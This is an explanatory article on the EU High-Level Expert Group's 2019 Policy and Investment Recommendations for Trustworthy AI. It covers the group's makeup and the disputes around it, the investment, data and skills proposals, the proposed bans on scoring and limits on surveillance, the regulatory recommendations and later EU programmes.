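# The EU High-Level Expert Group's Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (2019)

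## The expert group, its task and the structure of its report

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was an independent group of 52 experts that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. Its members came from companies, universities, civil society organisations and public bodies. They wrote two main reports. The first, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019, offers voluntary guidance to organisations that build or use AI. The second, the *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* of 26 June 2019, contains 33 recommendations to the EU institutions and the member states. Some of these would increase the development and use of AI in Europe, while others would protect people from it. Most of the later dispute over the Recommendations concerned the balance between the two.

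### The 2018 strategy

In October 2017 the European Council, in which the leaders of the member states set the EU's general direction, called for "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI. It invited the European Commission to propose a European approach to AI while ensuring high standards of data protection, digital rights and ethics. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a strategy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.

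TU Delft's *EU Communication on AI* sets out the strategy's three aims. The first was to strengthen Europe's technological and industrial capacity and increase the adoption of AI by companies and public bodies, through investment in research and better access to data. The Commission wanted combined public and private investment to reach €20 billion a year over the following decade. The second was to prepare for social and economic change by modernising education, helping workers through shifts in the labour market and adapting social protection. The third was to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

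The first and third aims could conflict. The expert group argued, from its early drafts onward, that they support each other, because people will use AI only if they trust it, so protection helps sales. This claim about customer behaviour is most convincing where the person at risk is also the customer. A job applicant whom an employer's software screens out never chose the software, and the employer may be quite happy with it.

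Much of what the strategy called for depended on national governments, so in December 2018 the Commission and the member states agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI with around 70 actions, to be updated every year. The expert group's policy advice was supposed to inform those updates.

### The members

The European Commission began recruiting members before the strategy appeared. Its March 2018 *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for a group of up to 30. Applicants could apply as individuals in a personal capacity, as individuals representing an interest shared by several organisations, or as organisations. Those in the personal category had to act independently and declare their interests. Members received travel and subsistence expenses but no pay.

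On 14 June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to the group, well over the number it had planned. Nathalie Smuha reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that they came from 28 countries and that 44% were women. Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, had coordinated the group from inside the Commission, so her article is an insider's account and in places a defence.

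How many of the members came from industry depends on when one counts. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, gave the European Parliament the official figures for the group's final line-up of 50:

- 23 from industry (46%)
- 17 from academia (34%)
- 6 from civil society (12%)
- 4 from government agencies and public authorities (8%)

EUobserver's press investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members: 26 from business, 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. The Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, which may explain the higher total. The business share is 46% on either count.

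Thiébaut Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation in the group, told EUobserver that the number of civil society representatives, six, was "very, very low". His own organisation got in only after a subsidiary union gave up its place. Weber also complained that nobody knew the selection criteria, but the call for applications lists them: relevant competence, no conflict of interest for those in the personal category, the capacity to represent others, and good English. The call promised a balance of know-how and interests only "as far as possible" and set no shares, so almost any mix would have satisfied it. EUobserver also reported that, according to internal documents, the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

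Thierry Breton, the commissioner who answered Parliament, defended the outcome by saying that the two reports covered research, deployment, data protection, business and law, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member and the director of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called the group very diverse. But in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, counted representation and expertise among the areas in which the Recommendations fall short.

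Industry and academia were also less separate than the headcount suggests. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Two of the academics it named, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, denied that the money influenced their work.

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the group, and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, was vice-chair. Under the terms of the call, the Commission's digital department picked the chair from among the members, on the group's recommendation.

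The group had to adopt its reports by consensus if possible, and otherwise by simple majority. Members who dissented in a vote could attach their reasons to the text. Smuha rightly argues that consensus kept any one camp from imposing its views on the rest, but such a rule also gives every camp something close to a veto.

### Two reports with different jobs

The Ethics Guidelines are meant for practitioners and the Recommendations for governments. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for consultation on 18 December, already made this division explicit. It stated that the Guidelines were no substitute for regulation and that the group's second report, which came out the following summer, would deal with that subject.

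Not everyone was content to wait. More than 500 comments came in over six weeks, and Smuha recounts that a number of them accused the draft of blurring ethics and law. The worst suspicion was of "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. The group responded by setting up a small legal task force to go through the text, and this changed the central definition. In the draft, Trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose", which lumped legal compliance together with values, and technical robustness. The final version has three. AI is trustworthy if it is

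1. lawful, in that it complies with all applicable laws and regulations;
2. ethical, in that it adheres to ethical principles and values; and
3. robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

The definition covers the people and processes around a system as well as the software. The Guidelines derive seven requirements from this definition and four underlying principles. People should keep control of their own decisions and be able to oversee the AI system. The system itself should be safe and technically robust, protect privacy and the quality of its data, be transparent, and treat people fairly, without discrimination. It should also serve the wellbeing of society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for what it does.

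Thomas Metzinger, a German ethicist, led the working group on red lines, uses of AI that should be forbidden whatever their benefits. The list of red lines did not make it into the final Guidelines, which have a section on "critical concerns" instead. According to EUobserver, Ala-Pietilä told Metzinger to take out any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and Metzinger said that industry members had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Smuha writes that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Her examples are other disputes, over whether to mention machines with general, human-level intelligence and whether to include a principle of doing good, so both accounts can be right.

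So the questions of law and prohibition were left for the second report. The group had little time to address them, because the two reports were published only eleven weeks apart.

### How the Recommendations are organised

The Recommendations have two chapters. The first, on impacts, covers the areas of European life that Trustworthy AI should benefit. The second, on enablers, covers what has to be in place for that to happen. Each chapter has four groups of recommendations, lettered A to H across the two chapters. The numbering below follows the list of all 33 headings in O'Sullivan's slides, *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*.

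| Chapter | Group | Recommendations | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | A | 1–5 | Humans and society |
| Impacts | B | 6–8 | Private sector |
| Impacts | C | 9–12 | Public sector |
| Impacts | D | 13–16 | Research and academia |
| Enablers | E | 17–20 | Data and infrastructure |
| Enablers | F | 21–25 | Skills and education |
| Enablers | G | 26–30 | Governance and regulation |
| Enablers | H | 31–33 | Funding and investment |

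This scheme still reflects the three aims of the 2018 strategy. Groups B, D, E and H mostly serve the first aim (capacity and uptake), group F the second and group G the third. Groups A and C are mixed. Smuha points out that both contain proposals for protective rules, as group G does, so anyone who reads only the chapter on regulation will miss some of the strictest ones.

The 33 headings cover more than 100 proposals, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a statement from a Dutch organisation whose founders helped to write the report. Honest summaries of so many proposals can look very different. ALLAI picked out 15 "eye-catching" ones and began with a ban on mass-scale scoring (rating large numbers of people on their behaviour or character) and limits on surveillance. The Commission's press release summarised the report in eleven points. The first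 included protecting people from harm, but regulation came ninth.

### Advice, and how strongly it is worded

The group's recommendations are not binding. According to a footnote in the call for applications, its reports "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up", and Commission expert groups have no power to make legal rules. The Commission's register of such groups, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), classes the AI HLEG as informal and temporary. But it also lists helping the Commission to prepare legislative proposals among the group's tasks, and this was how the advice could matter. The group wrote for the bodies that draft and pass EU law and spend public money, and for national governments, which it also addressed as buyers of AI systems.

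The recommendations are not binding, so the choice of verb affects how easily anyone can tell whether a government has followed them. A government told to "ban" a practice either bans it or visibly declines to, and if it is told to "introduce" something, one can likewise check later whether it did. A government told to "consider" a rule can examine it, reject it and still have done everything the experts asked.

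The headings in O'Sullivan's list vary in how firmly they are worded. Those on uptake and research tend to use direct verbs such as "boost", "increase", "expand" and "build". In group G, the experts ask lawmakers to "evaluate and potentially revise" existing EU laws, to "consider the need for new regulation" and to "consider whether" existing institutions need revision. The report is not this cautious throughout, since the first three lines of ALLAI's selection from the detailed proposals contain "ban", "refrain" and "counter". Summaries can also change the strength of a request, as when the Commission's press release turned the heading about considering new regulation into a slightly firmer call to "adopt new measures where needed".

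### The launch and the extra year

The group presented the Recommendations in Brussels on 26 June 2019, at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission had opened a year earlier so that companies, researchers, campaigners and citizens could comment on the experts' work. About 500 Alliance members attended. Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy and society, gave the opening address, and Ala-Pietilä presented the report. The afternoon's parallel workshops included one on competitiveness and one on the legal framework, titled "50 shades of (self?)-regulation". Two members of the group, Iris Plöger of the Federation of German Industries and Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation, were among the speakers at the workshop on the legal framework.

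Gabriel's response was warm and general. In the press release, which AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reprinted, the commissioner called the recommendations "an essential input" for the Commission's work with member states and said that trustworthy AI could become "a real competitive advantage" for Europe. The group had likewise argued that protection and growth go together. The Commission named only one concrete use for the report, the update of the Coordinated Plan due at the end of the year, and did not promise legislation.

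The press release led with the trial of a checklist from the Ethics Guidelines. The checklist turns the seven requirements into questions an organisation can ask about its own systems. The group had wanted to test it before publishing the Guidelines but ran out of time. More than 300 organisations had already expressed interest in testing it, and a survey for their feedback was to stay open until 1 December 2019.

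Partly because of that trial, the Commission extended the group's mandate by a year after the assembly, and the group produced two further documents in July 2020. One was the revised checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The other, *Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations*, examined how the 2019 proposals might work in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things. The mandate ended on 23 July with the publication of *Sectoral Considerations*. According to a statement that day from DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association whose director had represented industry in the group, the group concluded that Europeans were already well protected from harm and discrimination, and that the main obstacles to AI in those sectors were a lack of skills, shared data and digital infrastructure.

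## Proposals to build up AI: investment, research, data, skills and public services

In the introduction to the Recommendations, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that its Ethics Guidelines had helped to identify the AI that Europe wants, but that this was "not enough to ensure that Europe can also materialise the beneficial impact". People also have to build Trustworthy AI, pay for it and know how to use it. According to VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019), the group wanted it to become the only kind of AI in Europe. That would be hard for a continent that bought most of its systems from elsewhere.

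The group expected AI sold between businesses to matter more for Europe than the consumer services of the American and Chinese technology giants. Many of its proposals therefore concern companies that might use AI, as well as the few that develop it.

### Companies and research

*An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019) explains that the group considered the uptake of AI by small and medium-sized firms crucial because these firms account for 56% of Europe's business turnover. A small manufacturer may have no one on staff who can tell whether a supplier's AI product works. Under recommendation 6, governments would earmark money for AI, help firms train their employees and give smaller firms technical advice. In recommendation 7, the group wanted to make it easier for companies and research institutes to form partnerships and find funding, so that research results reach the market.

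Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) describes two stages in Recommendation 8. In the short term, policymakers would analyse several AI "ecosystems", meaning the companies, research institutions and policymakers active in one sector. In the medium term, they would set up a Sectoral Multi-Stakeholder Alliance for each strategic sector. The work is divided by sector because the obstacles differ. For example, a hospital that wants to use AI on scans has to deal with patient confidentiality, while a factory may only need its machines to record data in the same format.

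Recommendations 13 to 16 deal with research. A European roadmap would set common priorities, which should help national programmes avoid paying for the same work twice. The group also asked for more money and less bureaucracy for basic and applied research, and suggested funding business incubators, laboratories and hackathons that bring disciplines together. Some of the research would examine AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the rule of law, which governments would monitor under recommendation 5. Europe then had more AI researchers than any other region, but a December 2018 Elsevier analysis, cited by VentureBeat, predicted that China would overtake it if growth rates persisted. The group therefore wanted Europe to train researchers, keep them and recruit more from abroad.

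### Data sharing and data donation

Developers need data to train most AI systems, but much of Europe's data is held by organisations that cannot or will not share it. The group proposed that governments fund technical methods, such as encryption, for sharing data quickly, securely and legally, and promote common standards so that organisations can understand each other's records. Governments would also support computing infrastructure across the member states and protect it by building on the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act.

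The group also suggested that governments consider a data donor scheme, in which people give their data for specific purposes. A patient might allow researchers to use her heart scans to develop a diagnostic tool, but not allow an insurer to see them. Donors are unlikely to be typical of the population, however, so a tool trained on their scans may work less well for other people. More generally, the group asked for safeguards against discrimination that arises from limited datasets, as Ní Cheallacháin notes.

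### Government as a provider and a customer

Recommendations 9 to 12 cover the public sector, and Recommendation 12 is about safeguarding fundamental rights. *EU agency calls for 'human-centric' AI in public service* (Jenkins, 2019) lists the detailed proposals. Public services would be digital from end to end and work across borders, with a single point of contact, and anyone could ask to deal with a person instead of an AI system. Under the heading "Government as a Platform", public bodies would digitise their records, teach their staff to handle data and create public databases of non-personal data that others could use to train AI.

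The group also proposed that governments use their purchasing power to shape the AI market. Public buyers would set aside money for innovative AI and accept only systems that are lawful, ethical and robust. Contractors would hand over the data they produce during the contract so that the public sector could reuse it.

Summaries of this last proposal list much the same exceptions but differ on how firm it was. Jenkins says governments should "require" the return of data unless this would infringe the company's intellectual property or the data is not of public interest. Inside Privacy reports a much weaker version, in which governments should "consider introducing a requirement", and only for data that is of general public interest and not proprietary to the company.

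Suppose that a city wants software that adjusts its traffic lights to the traffic. Under these proposals, the purchase might go as follows:

1. Before inviting bids, the city assesses the risks and consults the relevant authorities. Cameras at junctions film faces and number plates, so it asks the data protection authority. It also asks a cybersecurity agency, because an intruder could tamper with the lights.
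2. The city sets aside part of its budget for an innovative system and writes the three criteria into the tender. It can test robustness by switching off a camera and watching what the lights do. "Ethical" is harder to test, but the city could, for example, rule out systems that speed up cars by making pedestrians wait much longer.
3. The contract lists the data that the supplier must return. Hourly vehicle counts are of public interest and reveal no trade secrets, so the city gets them. The supplier keeps its code and its trained model.
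4. The city publishes the counts, without personal data, in a standard format. A university uses them to study air pollution, and a rival company uses them to develop a competing product, which gives the city more choice when the contract ends.

An experienced city lawyer would expect trouble at the third step because some data falls between the two categories.

The lawyer and the city are hypothetical, but the difficulty is real. If the supplier has cleaned and labelled hours of camera footage, both sides can plausibly claim the resulting data. The city should settle ownership before it signs the contract, since it will have little leverage afterwards. A large city could probably insist on good terms even without a national rule, but a small town might not be able to, so the difference between "require" and "consider" matters most to small towns.

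### Education, retraining and a say for workers

The group wanted everyone in Europe to have a basic understanding of AI. It proposed an elementary AI course for all citizens, a common framework of AI skills and an annual AI Awareness Day on Alan Turing's birthday. It also wanted to change curricula from pre-school to university and bring more women into science and technology. For children, ALLAI's list includes critical thinking, judgement, creativity and empathy, and programming was not the main focus.

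For adults, governments would map skills shortages and give companies incentives to retrain their staff, and companies would work with training providers. Part of the money would come from the European Social Fund and the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which supports people who lose their jobs in major restructurings.

Under Recommendation 3, on AI at work, employers would consult workers and their representatives and involve them in designing the systems that affect their jobs. This "co-creation" goes further than consultation, which lets staff object to a new system. Warehouse staff who help design scheduling software, for example, can point out early that its timetable leaves no time to clear a blocked aisle. The group also wanted employers to address de-skilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people stop practising once a machine takes over the task.

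### The investment proposals

Ní Cheallacháin describes three main sources of money: a new European Transition Fund, a larger Globalisation Adjustment Fund for retraining, and the existing InvestEU programme, which uses public money to attract private investment. The group also urged member states to agree quickly on the Commission's proposals for the EU's next long-term budget.

The only sum Ní Cheallacháin mentions is €20 billion a year. This figure came from the Commission's 2018 strategy and was repeated in the Coordinated Plan, so it was not a new demand by the experts. In Recommendation 31, the group asks for "adequate funding" for everything else in the report, without giving an amount. In Recommendation 33, it links investment to its other aim, trustworthiness, by calling for an investment climate that "rewards Trustworthy AI".

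### Trying the advice out on three sectors

The group held workshops in April 2020 for *Sectoral Considerations*, its July 2020 report on the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. According to the summary *HLEGAI Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2020), the group separated justice and law enforcement from other online government services. That was sensible, since a mistake by a police system can deprive someone of their liberty. The pandemic had made the work on healthcare more urgent.

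Participants from all three sectors found the 2019 proposals relevant but wanted versions that fitted their own field. They worried about the skills gap and whether they could obtain good data in compatible formats. DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) adds slow digital networks and regulatory uncertainty to these obstacles. These complaints support the group's recommendations on retraining, data standards and infrastructure.

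The other summary calls for safeguards on transparency, explainability and safety, and for systems that reduce existing discrimination instead of making it worse, whereas DIGITALEUROPE said Europeans were already well protected. *Artificial intelligence shaping Europe's digital future*, from Fraunhofer IAO, a German research institute involved in the group's work, says the 2020 results made the earlier findings usable for companies and public bodies. That is truer of the checklist for AI developers than of the sectoral report, which ended by encouraging the Commission to investigate each sector further.

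### Was maximum uptake the real aim?

The digital rights organisation Access Now objected to this half of the report on the day it came out, although its European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the expert group. Access Now argued that the "overriding aim" was to achieve as much uptake as possible, as soon as possible, at the expense of making AI trustworthy. Hidvegi wanted clear safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead of more AI in every sector. The organisation did welcome the proposals to ban mass-scale scoring, limit biometrics and develop criteria for red lines.

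The headings give this objection some support. Recommendation 6 is to "boost the uptake of AI technology and services across sectors", without suggesting that some sectors might need less. Fourteen of the 33 recommendations are in the groups on business, research, data and funding, and only five are in the group on governance and regulation.

The best reply to Hidvegi's point about priorities is that some of the spending would itself protect people, because the group asked for Trustworthy AI, which DataEthics.eu pointed out needs investment in areas such as anonymisation, impact assessments and staff training. The Commission had also asked for advice on promoting AI. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), the tasks of the working group on policy and investment included measures to strengthen competitiveness, guidance for a research agenda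 and a European network of AI laboratories. These tasks explain the emphasis on uptake, but they do not answer Hidvegi's point.

Others thought the group had been too cautious. Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, praised the proposals on talent, applied research and technology transfer but criticised the group for stressing ethics and missing an opportunity to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Inside Privacy reports, however, that the group asked whether data protection rules were too rigid about researchers' access to public data.

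### Veale on power and enforcement

Veale argued that the group neglected five matters: when not to use AI, the communities that AI affects, the infrastructure behind data, corporate power and the capacity to enforce rules. The first criticism is the most convincing. In the traffic-light example, the city checks whether the system is safe and lawful, but it never has to consider whether a bus lane would work better. A ban can stop a harmful system, and the group said that AI should not worsen human relationships in public services, but neither would stop a city from buying a useless system that does no harm.

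The recommendations give some affected communities more say than others. Workers would help to design systems, users could give feedback, and civil society organisations would get tools for detecting bias in government decisions. A tenant or benefit claimant would have less say than workers, mostly a chance to complain once the system was running.

The group addressed corporate power to some extent. It wanted competition authorities to consider a company's data advantages when assessing its market power, and data return would keep some public data out of a single supplier's hands. But the four recommendations on data and infrastructure are mainly about building more of both, while Veale's complaint was about the power that comes with controlling them.

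On enforcement, the group asks governments in recommendation 29 of O'Sullivan's list to "consider whether existing institutional structures, competences and capacities need revision". The group leaves that assessment to others. Veale cites the annual reports of two British regulators and a 2019 overview of the resources available to Europe's data protection authorities, which is the kind of evidence needed to decide how many inspectors to hire.

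### Sileno on expert panels and the meaning of AI

In *Of Duels, Trials and Simplifying Systems* (2020), Sileno, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, criticised the group's picture of how organisations work. Sileno read both reports as describing a model in which a panel of experts and stakeholders decides what a system should do and developers then carry out the decision. Sileno argued that the employees who deal with the public see the mistakes but usually have no power to correct them. Managers fix the most common or serious failures, while people with unusual cases continue to suffer.

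Co-creation with workers and feedback from users are partial answers, since both involve people who see the failures. Sileno proposed a more ambitious layer of machine-readable norms, called "normware", that would guide software much as law guides people. In a rare-disease patient registry, for example, programmers currently combine each patient's consent, the data-sharing agreements and the law into a single access rule. Normware would keep these separate so that people could see and change them. Sileno acknowledges that no such layer exists yet, so it would have belonged in the group's research roadmap, not among the policies that governments could adopt in 2019.

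Sileno also complained that neither report defines AI and that both focus mostly on machine learning, neglecting systems that reason from explicit rules. The group had published a separate paper on the definition of AI on the same day as the Ethics Guidelines, and the European Parliament (2022) lists it next to the two reports. The spending proposals do favour machine learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power. Sileno warned that a theoretical advance could make expensive infrastructure obsolete, but this has not happened so far, and the EU is now building much larger computing facilities. Sileno also warned that technical training could lose value as AI improves, while competence in human matters becomes more valuable. The group partly agreed, given the skills it wanted schools to teach.

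### What exists in 2026

The European Commission credits the group's two reports with shaping the concept of Trustworthy AI and contributing to the Commission's approach to AI. For particular spending programmes, the evidence of influence is mostly that they resemble the group's recommendations. Several had already been proposed when the group wrote, and it was urging governments to approve them. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Download* (2024) gives their total budgets, which cover many fields besides AI: €95.5 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe, €26.2 billion for InvestEU and €7.59 billion for the Digital Europe Programme.

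The largest programme for AI itself is InvestAI, which the Commission launched in 2025 to mobilise €200 billion, equal to ten years at the old target of €20 billion a year. Tech Policy Press' *Private investors are steering Europe's AI race* breaks this down into €50 billion that the Commission assembled largely from existing programmes and €150 billion that private investors pledged over five years, some of which they might have invested anyway.

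Computing facilities have grown well beyond anything in the summaries of the 2019 report. The EU and its member states are investing €10 billion in "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative*. The planned "gigafactories" would each have around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories, as EUbusiness reports. In its 2025 AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission also proposed creating "data labs" within the AI factories to pool and share data, and refocusing its Digital Innovation Hubs on helping smaller firms and public bodies adopt AI. These measures all resemble recommendations 6 and 17 to 19.

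A high-level group separate from the AI expert group reported on data sharing between companies and governments. The European Commission's *Experts say privately held data available in the European Union* (2020) announced that report, and Open Future's *Public data commons* (2022) refers to the group's recommendations in the debate over the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data.

The sectoral alliances have a closer counterpart in the European Commission's *Apply AI Alliance*, which brings companies and other interested parties together for annual workshops on the eleven sectors covered by the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025. It grew out of the European AI Alliance, the forum that the expert group had steered. This connects it to the expert group but does not prove that anyone was following recommendation 8.

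Public buyers now have some help with buying trustworthy AI. The Public Buyers Community's *Public Sector Tech Watch* describes model contract clauses for these purchases and a protocol that Barcelona's city council adopted for its own algorithms. But the European Commission's *EU study calls for strategic AI adoption to transform public sector services* reports that complex procurement and poor data management hold back AI in public services, and StepUp StartUps' *Public Sector Services and the AI opportunity* (2025) finds that start-ups win less of this business than they could. Skills programmes also continue. EUbusiness' *Brussels opens EUR 140m calls for AI projects* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Commission opened €140 million of calls under Digital Europe, which included advanced digital skills and €55 million for generative AI in areas such as public administration.

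Private investment has also increased. AI's share of European venture capital has risen to 27%, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), compared with nearly 50% worldwide in the first half of 2025. It is hard to tell whether Europe has met the target of €20 billion a year. In 2024 the EU's auditors called for better planning and coordination of AI investment, and Open Future (2026) found that estimates of AI funding are still hard to verify or compare.

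## Proposals to limit AI: prohibited uses and new regulation

The expert group also argued that AI's potential to harm people may require governments to "provide appropriate safeguards to protect individuals and society". It warned that governments themselves might feel a "strong temptation" to secure society with a pervasive surveillance system, which it called "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". This wording leaves open whether moderate levels of surveillance are acceptable.

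The group asks governments to "protect the integrity of humans, society and the environment" (Recommendation 2 in O'Sullivan's list) and to "safeguard fundamental rights in AI-based public services and protect societal infrastructures" (Recommendation 12). These requests are so general that hardly any government would refuse them, but the detailed proposals are much more specific.

### Prohibited and restricted uses

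The group's proposals use verbs ranging from "ban" to "monitor". Most of the wording in the table comes from ALLAI's selection of proposals. The request about national security comes from Smart Cities Dive's summary, and the one about disclosure comes from JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019).

| Use of AI | What the group asked for |
|---|---|
| Mass-scale scoring of individuals | "Ban" it |
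| Disproportionate and mass surveillance | "Refrain from" it |
| Surveillance for national security | Set clear, strict rules |
| Commercial surveillance | "Counter" it |
| Tracking, identifying or profiling people through biometric recognition | "Refrain from" it where it is "unjustified" |
| AI systems that deal with people | "Mandatory self-identification" as non-human |
| Automated lethal weapons, including cyber weapons | "Monitor and restrict" their development |
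| Legal personality for AI systems or robots | "Refrain from establishing" it |
| Other harmful uses | "Define red lines" and discuss them with stakeholders |

Scoring is the only practice in the table that the group wanted to ban outright. In The Verge's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, Vincent (2019) described it as assessing people's moral or ethical integrity, using data that could include "everything from criminal records to their behavior on social media". A bank's credit score also rates millions of people on their behaviour, but it estimates whether they will repay a loan, so a ban on judging people's character would not cover it. Some commercial schemes are harder to classify. Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) reported that the messaging company Line had just announced its own rating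 system.

Vincent also wrote that the group wanted to ban AI for mass surveillance, which slightly overstates the request. The group asked governments to "refrain" from it, and a government that refrains limits only itself, so its successor can change course without repealing anything. For national security, the group asked for strict rules instead. The EU could not have done much more there, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. A government could "counter" commercial surveillance by enforcing privacy law more strictly, which would annoy advertisers, or by forbidding companies to track people across websites, which would put some advertisers out of business.

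Biometric recognition identifies or assesses people by their bodies or behaviour, such as their faces or voices. The proposed limit applies to "unjustified" uses, so its scope depends mostly on what counts as justified. Police who scan a railway station for a missing child will say their use is justified, and so will a shop that scans its customers for known shoplifters. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) called the limits on emotional tracking "maddeningly vague".

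The disclosure rule is much clearer. Organisations that deploy an AI system would have to "disclose that in reality the system is non-human". A bank whose chatbot answers customers as "Anna" would have to tell them that Anna is software. Disclosure would cost the bank almost nothing, and any customer could check whether the bank complies.

According to Inside Privacy, the recommendations also include tools to protect vulnerable groups and a duty of care on suppliers of consumer AI to make their services accessible. For children, the group proposed a "clean slate" at adulthood, which would free them from data others had stored about them. The British technology trade association techUK objected in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that data protection law already protects children. The law does protect them, and it often lets people demand that a company delete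 their data, but an eighteen-year-old may not know who has kept her school test results or the photographs her parents posted.

The expert group advised against giving robots legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. As the French magazine Planète Robots (2019) pointed out, this went against a 2017 resolution on robotics in which the European Parliament had suggested a similar status for robots. Such a status would give victims a party to sue when a self-learning robot causes damage that nobody could have foreseen. But a robot has only the money that someone gives it, so a manufacturer could let a machine with almost no money bear the liability. Compulsory insurance would pay victims without creating that loophole. *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, from COMECE, the Catholic bishops' commission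 for the EU, welcomed the group's clear position.

The group asked policymakers to define most of the red lines in a dialogue with stakeholders. Its own members had failed to do roughly the same thing in the spring, and the Ethics Guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead of red lines. The June recommendations took a stronger position on these concerns. According to techUK, which disliked the change, the group now called for meaningful oversight and new regulation to address them.

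### From existing law to new duties

In recommendations 26 to 30, the group described how lawmakers could work out what rules they needed, starting with existing laws, but it did not propose a finished AI law.

Under Recommendation 27, policymakers would map and evaluate all the EU laws that are particularly relevant to AI. Inside Privacy reports that the expert group asked whether data protection law protects people too little by excluding non-personal data from its transparency and explainability requirements. Suppose a city uses anonymous passenger counts to decide which bus routes to cut. Someone could lose their only way to get to work, but data protection law would give them no right to an explanation because the decision used no personal data.

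Recommendation 26 calls for policy-making based on "a risk-based and multi-stakeholder approach". In a risk-based system, the rules become stricter as harm becomes more likely or more severe. Software that helps doctors decide who needs surgery needs much more supervision than software that recommends songs, because a bad song recommendation does little harm. For AI that ALLAI calls "specifically risky", the group wanted policymakers to follow the precautionary principle instead, which lets them act against serious possible harm before the evidence is complete.

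If regulators must show how likely a harm is before they act, the public is exposed to the system while they collect the evidence. Acting earlier, as a precaution, can prevent this exposure, but companies may lose sales of a product that would have turned out to be safe. Precaution makes most sense where the harm would be hard to undo, and it may also give companies a reason to develop less intrusive methods. But someone still has to decide, without complete evidence, which systems are risky enough to justify it.

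In Recommendation 28, the group asks policymakers to "consider the need for new regulation to ensure adequate protection from adverse impacts". The main candidate is a Trustworthy AI assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The assessment would be "mandatory", although the group only asks policymakers to "consider introducing" it. They would also consider requirements for traceability, auditability, oversight before a system goes into use, and redress when it causes harm.

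Recommendation 29 concerns the institutions that would supervise these measures. The group asked the EU to consider a new institutional structure for Trustworthy AI to fill "an existing governance gap", according to a passage in a mailing-list post that shared Vincent's article. One of its tasks would be to help develop the EU's AI policy. Smart Cities Dive reports that governments would also develop ways to audit AI systems and consider certifying them.

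The same recommendation includes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. The company learns early what the law requires, and the regulator sees how the technology behaves before writing detailed rules for it. A sandbox for medical software might begin with old patient records and move on to a single hospital. Once the software is used in the hospital, the regulator has to make sure that patients keep their usual rights and that someone can stop the trial.

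In Recommendation 30, the group asks for "governance mechanisms for a Single Market for Trustworthy AI in Europe". Policymakers would harmonise the rules and agree on a strategy for cooperation between member states. Without common rules, a company might have to pass one assessment in France and a different one in Poland. Large companies can afford separate assessments more easily than small ones, so harmonisation would also help smaller firms, which is one of the group's aims.

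### What the duties would ask of a hiring company

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs. The software scores each person's CV and recorded video interview, and employers invite the top fifth to meet them. A low score can keep someone from getting a job, so the system would probably count as having a significant effect on people's lives.

The company would start with the assessment, using questions based on the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines. One question is whether the software treats women fairly. The company trained it on ten years of its customers' hiring decisions, in which managers often passed over people with gaps in their careers. The software has learned to do the same, which puts mothers returning to work at a disadvantage. The company can set the software to ignore gaps, but the company also has to look for other details that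 reveal them, such as the date of an applicant's last training course.

For traceability, the company would record which version of the software scored each applicant and what data it used. Otherwise nobody could reconstruct why an applicant was rejected in March if the software was updated in April. Auditability means that an outsider can test the system without relying on the company's word, for example by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year employment gap and comparing the scores. Prior oversight would involve an authority before the software screened its first real applicant. The choice of authority depends on the review of institutions in Recommendation 29.

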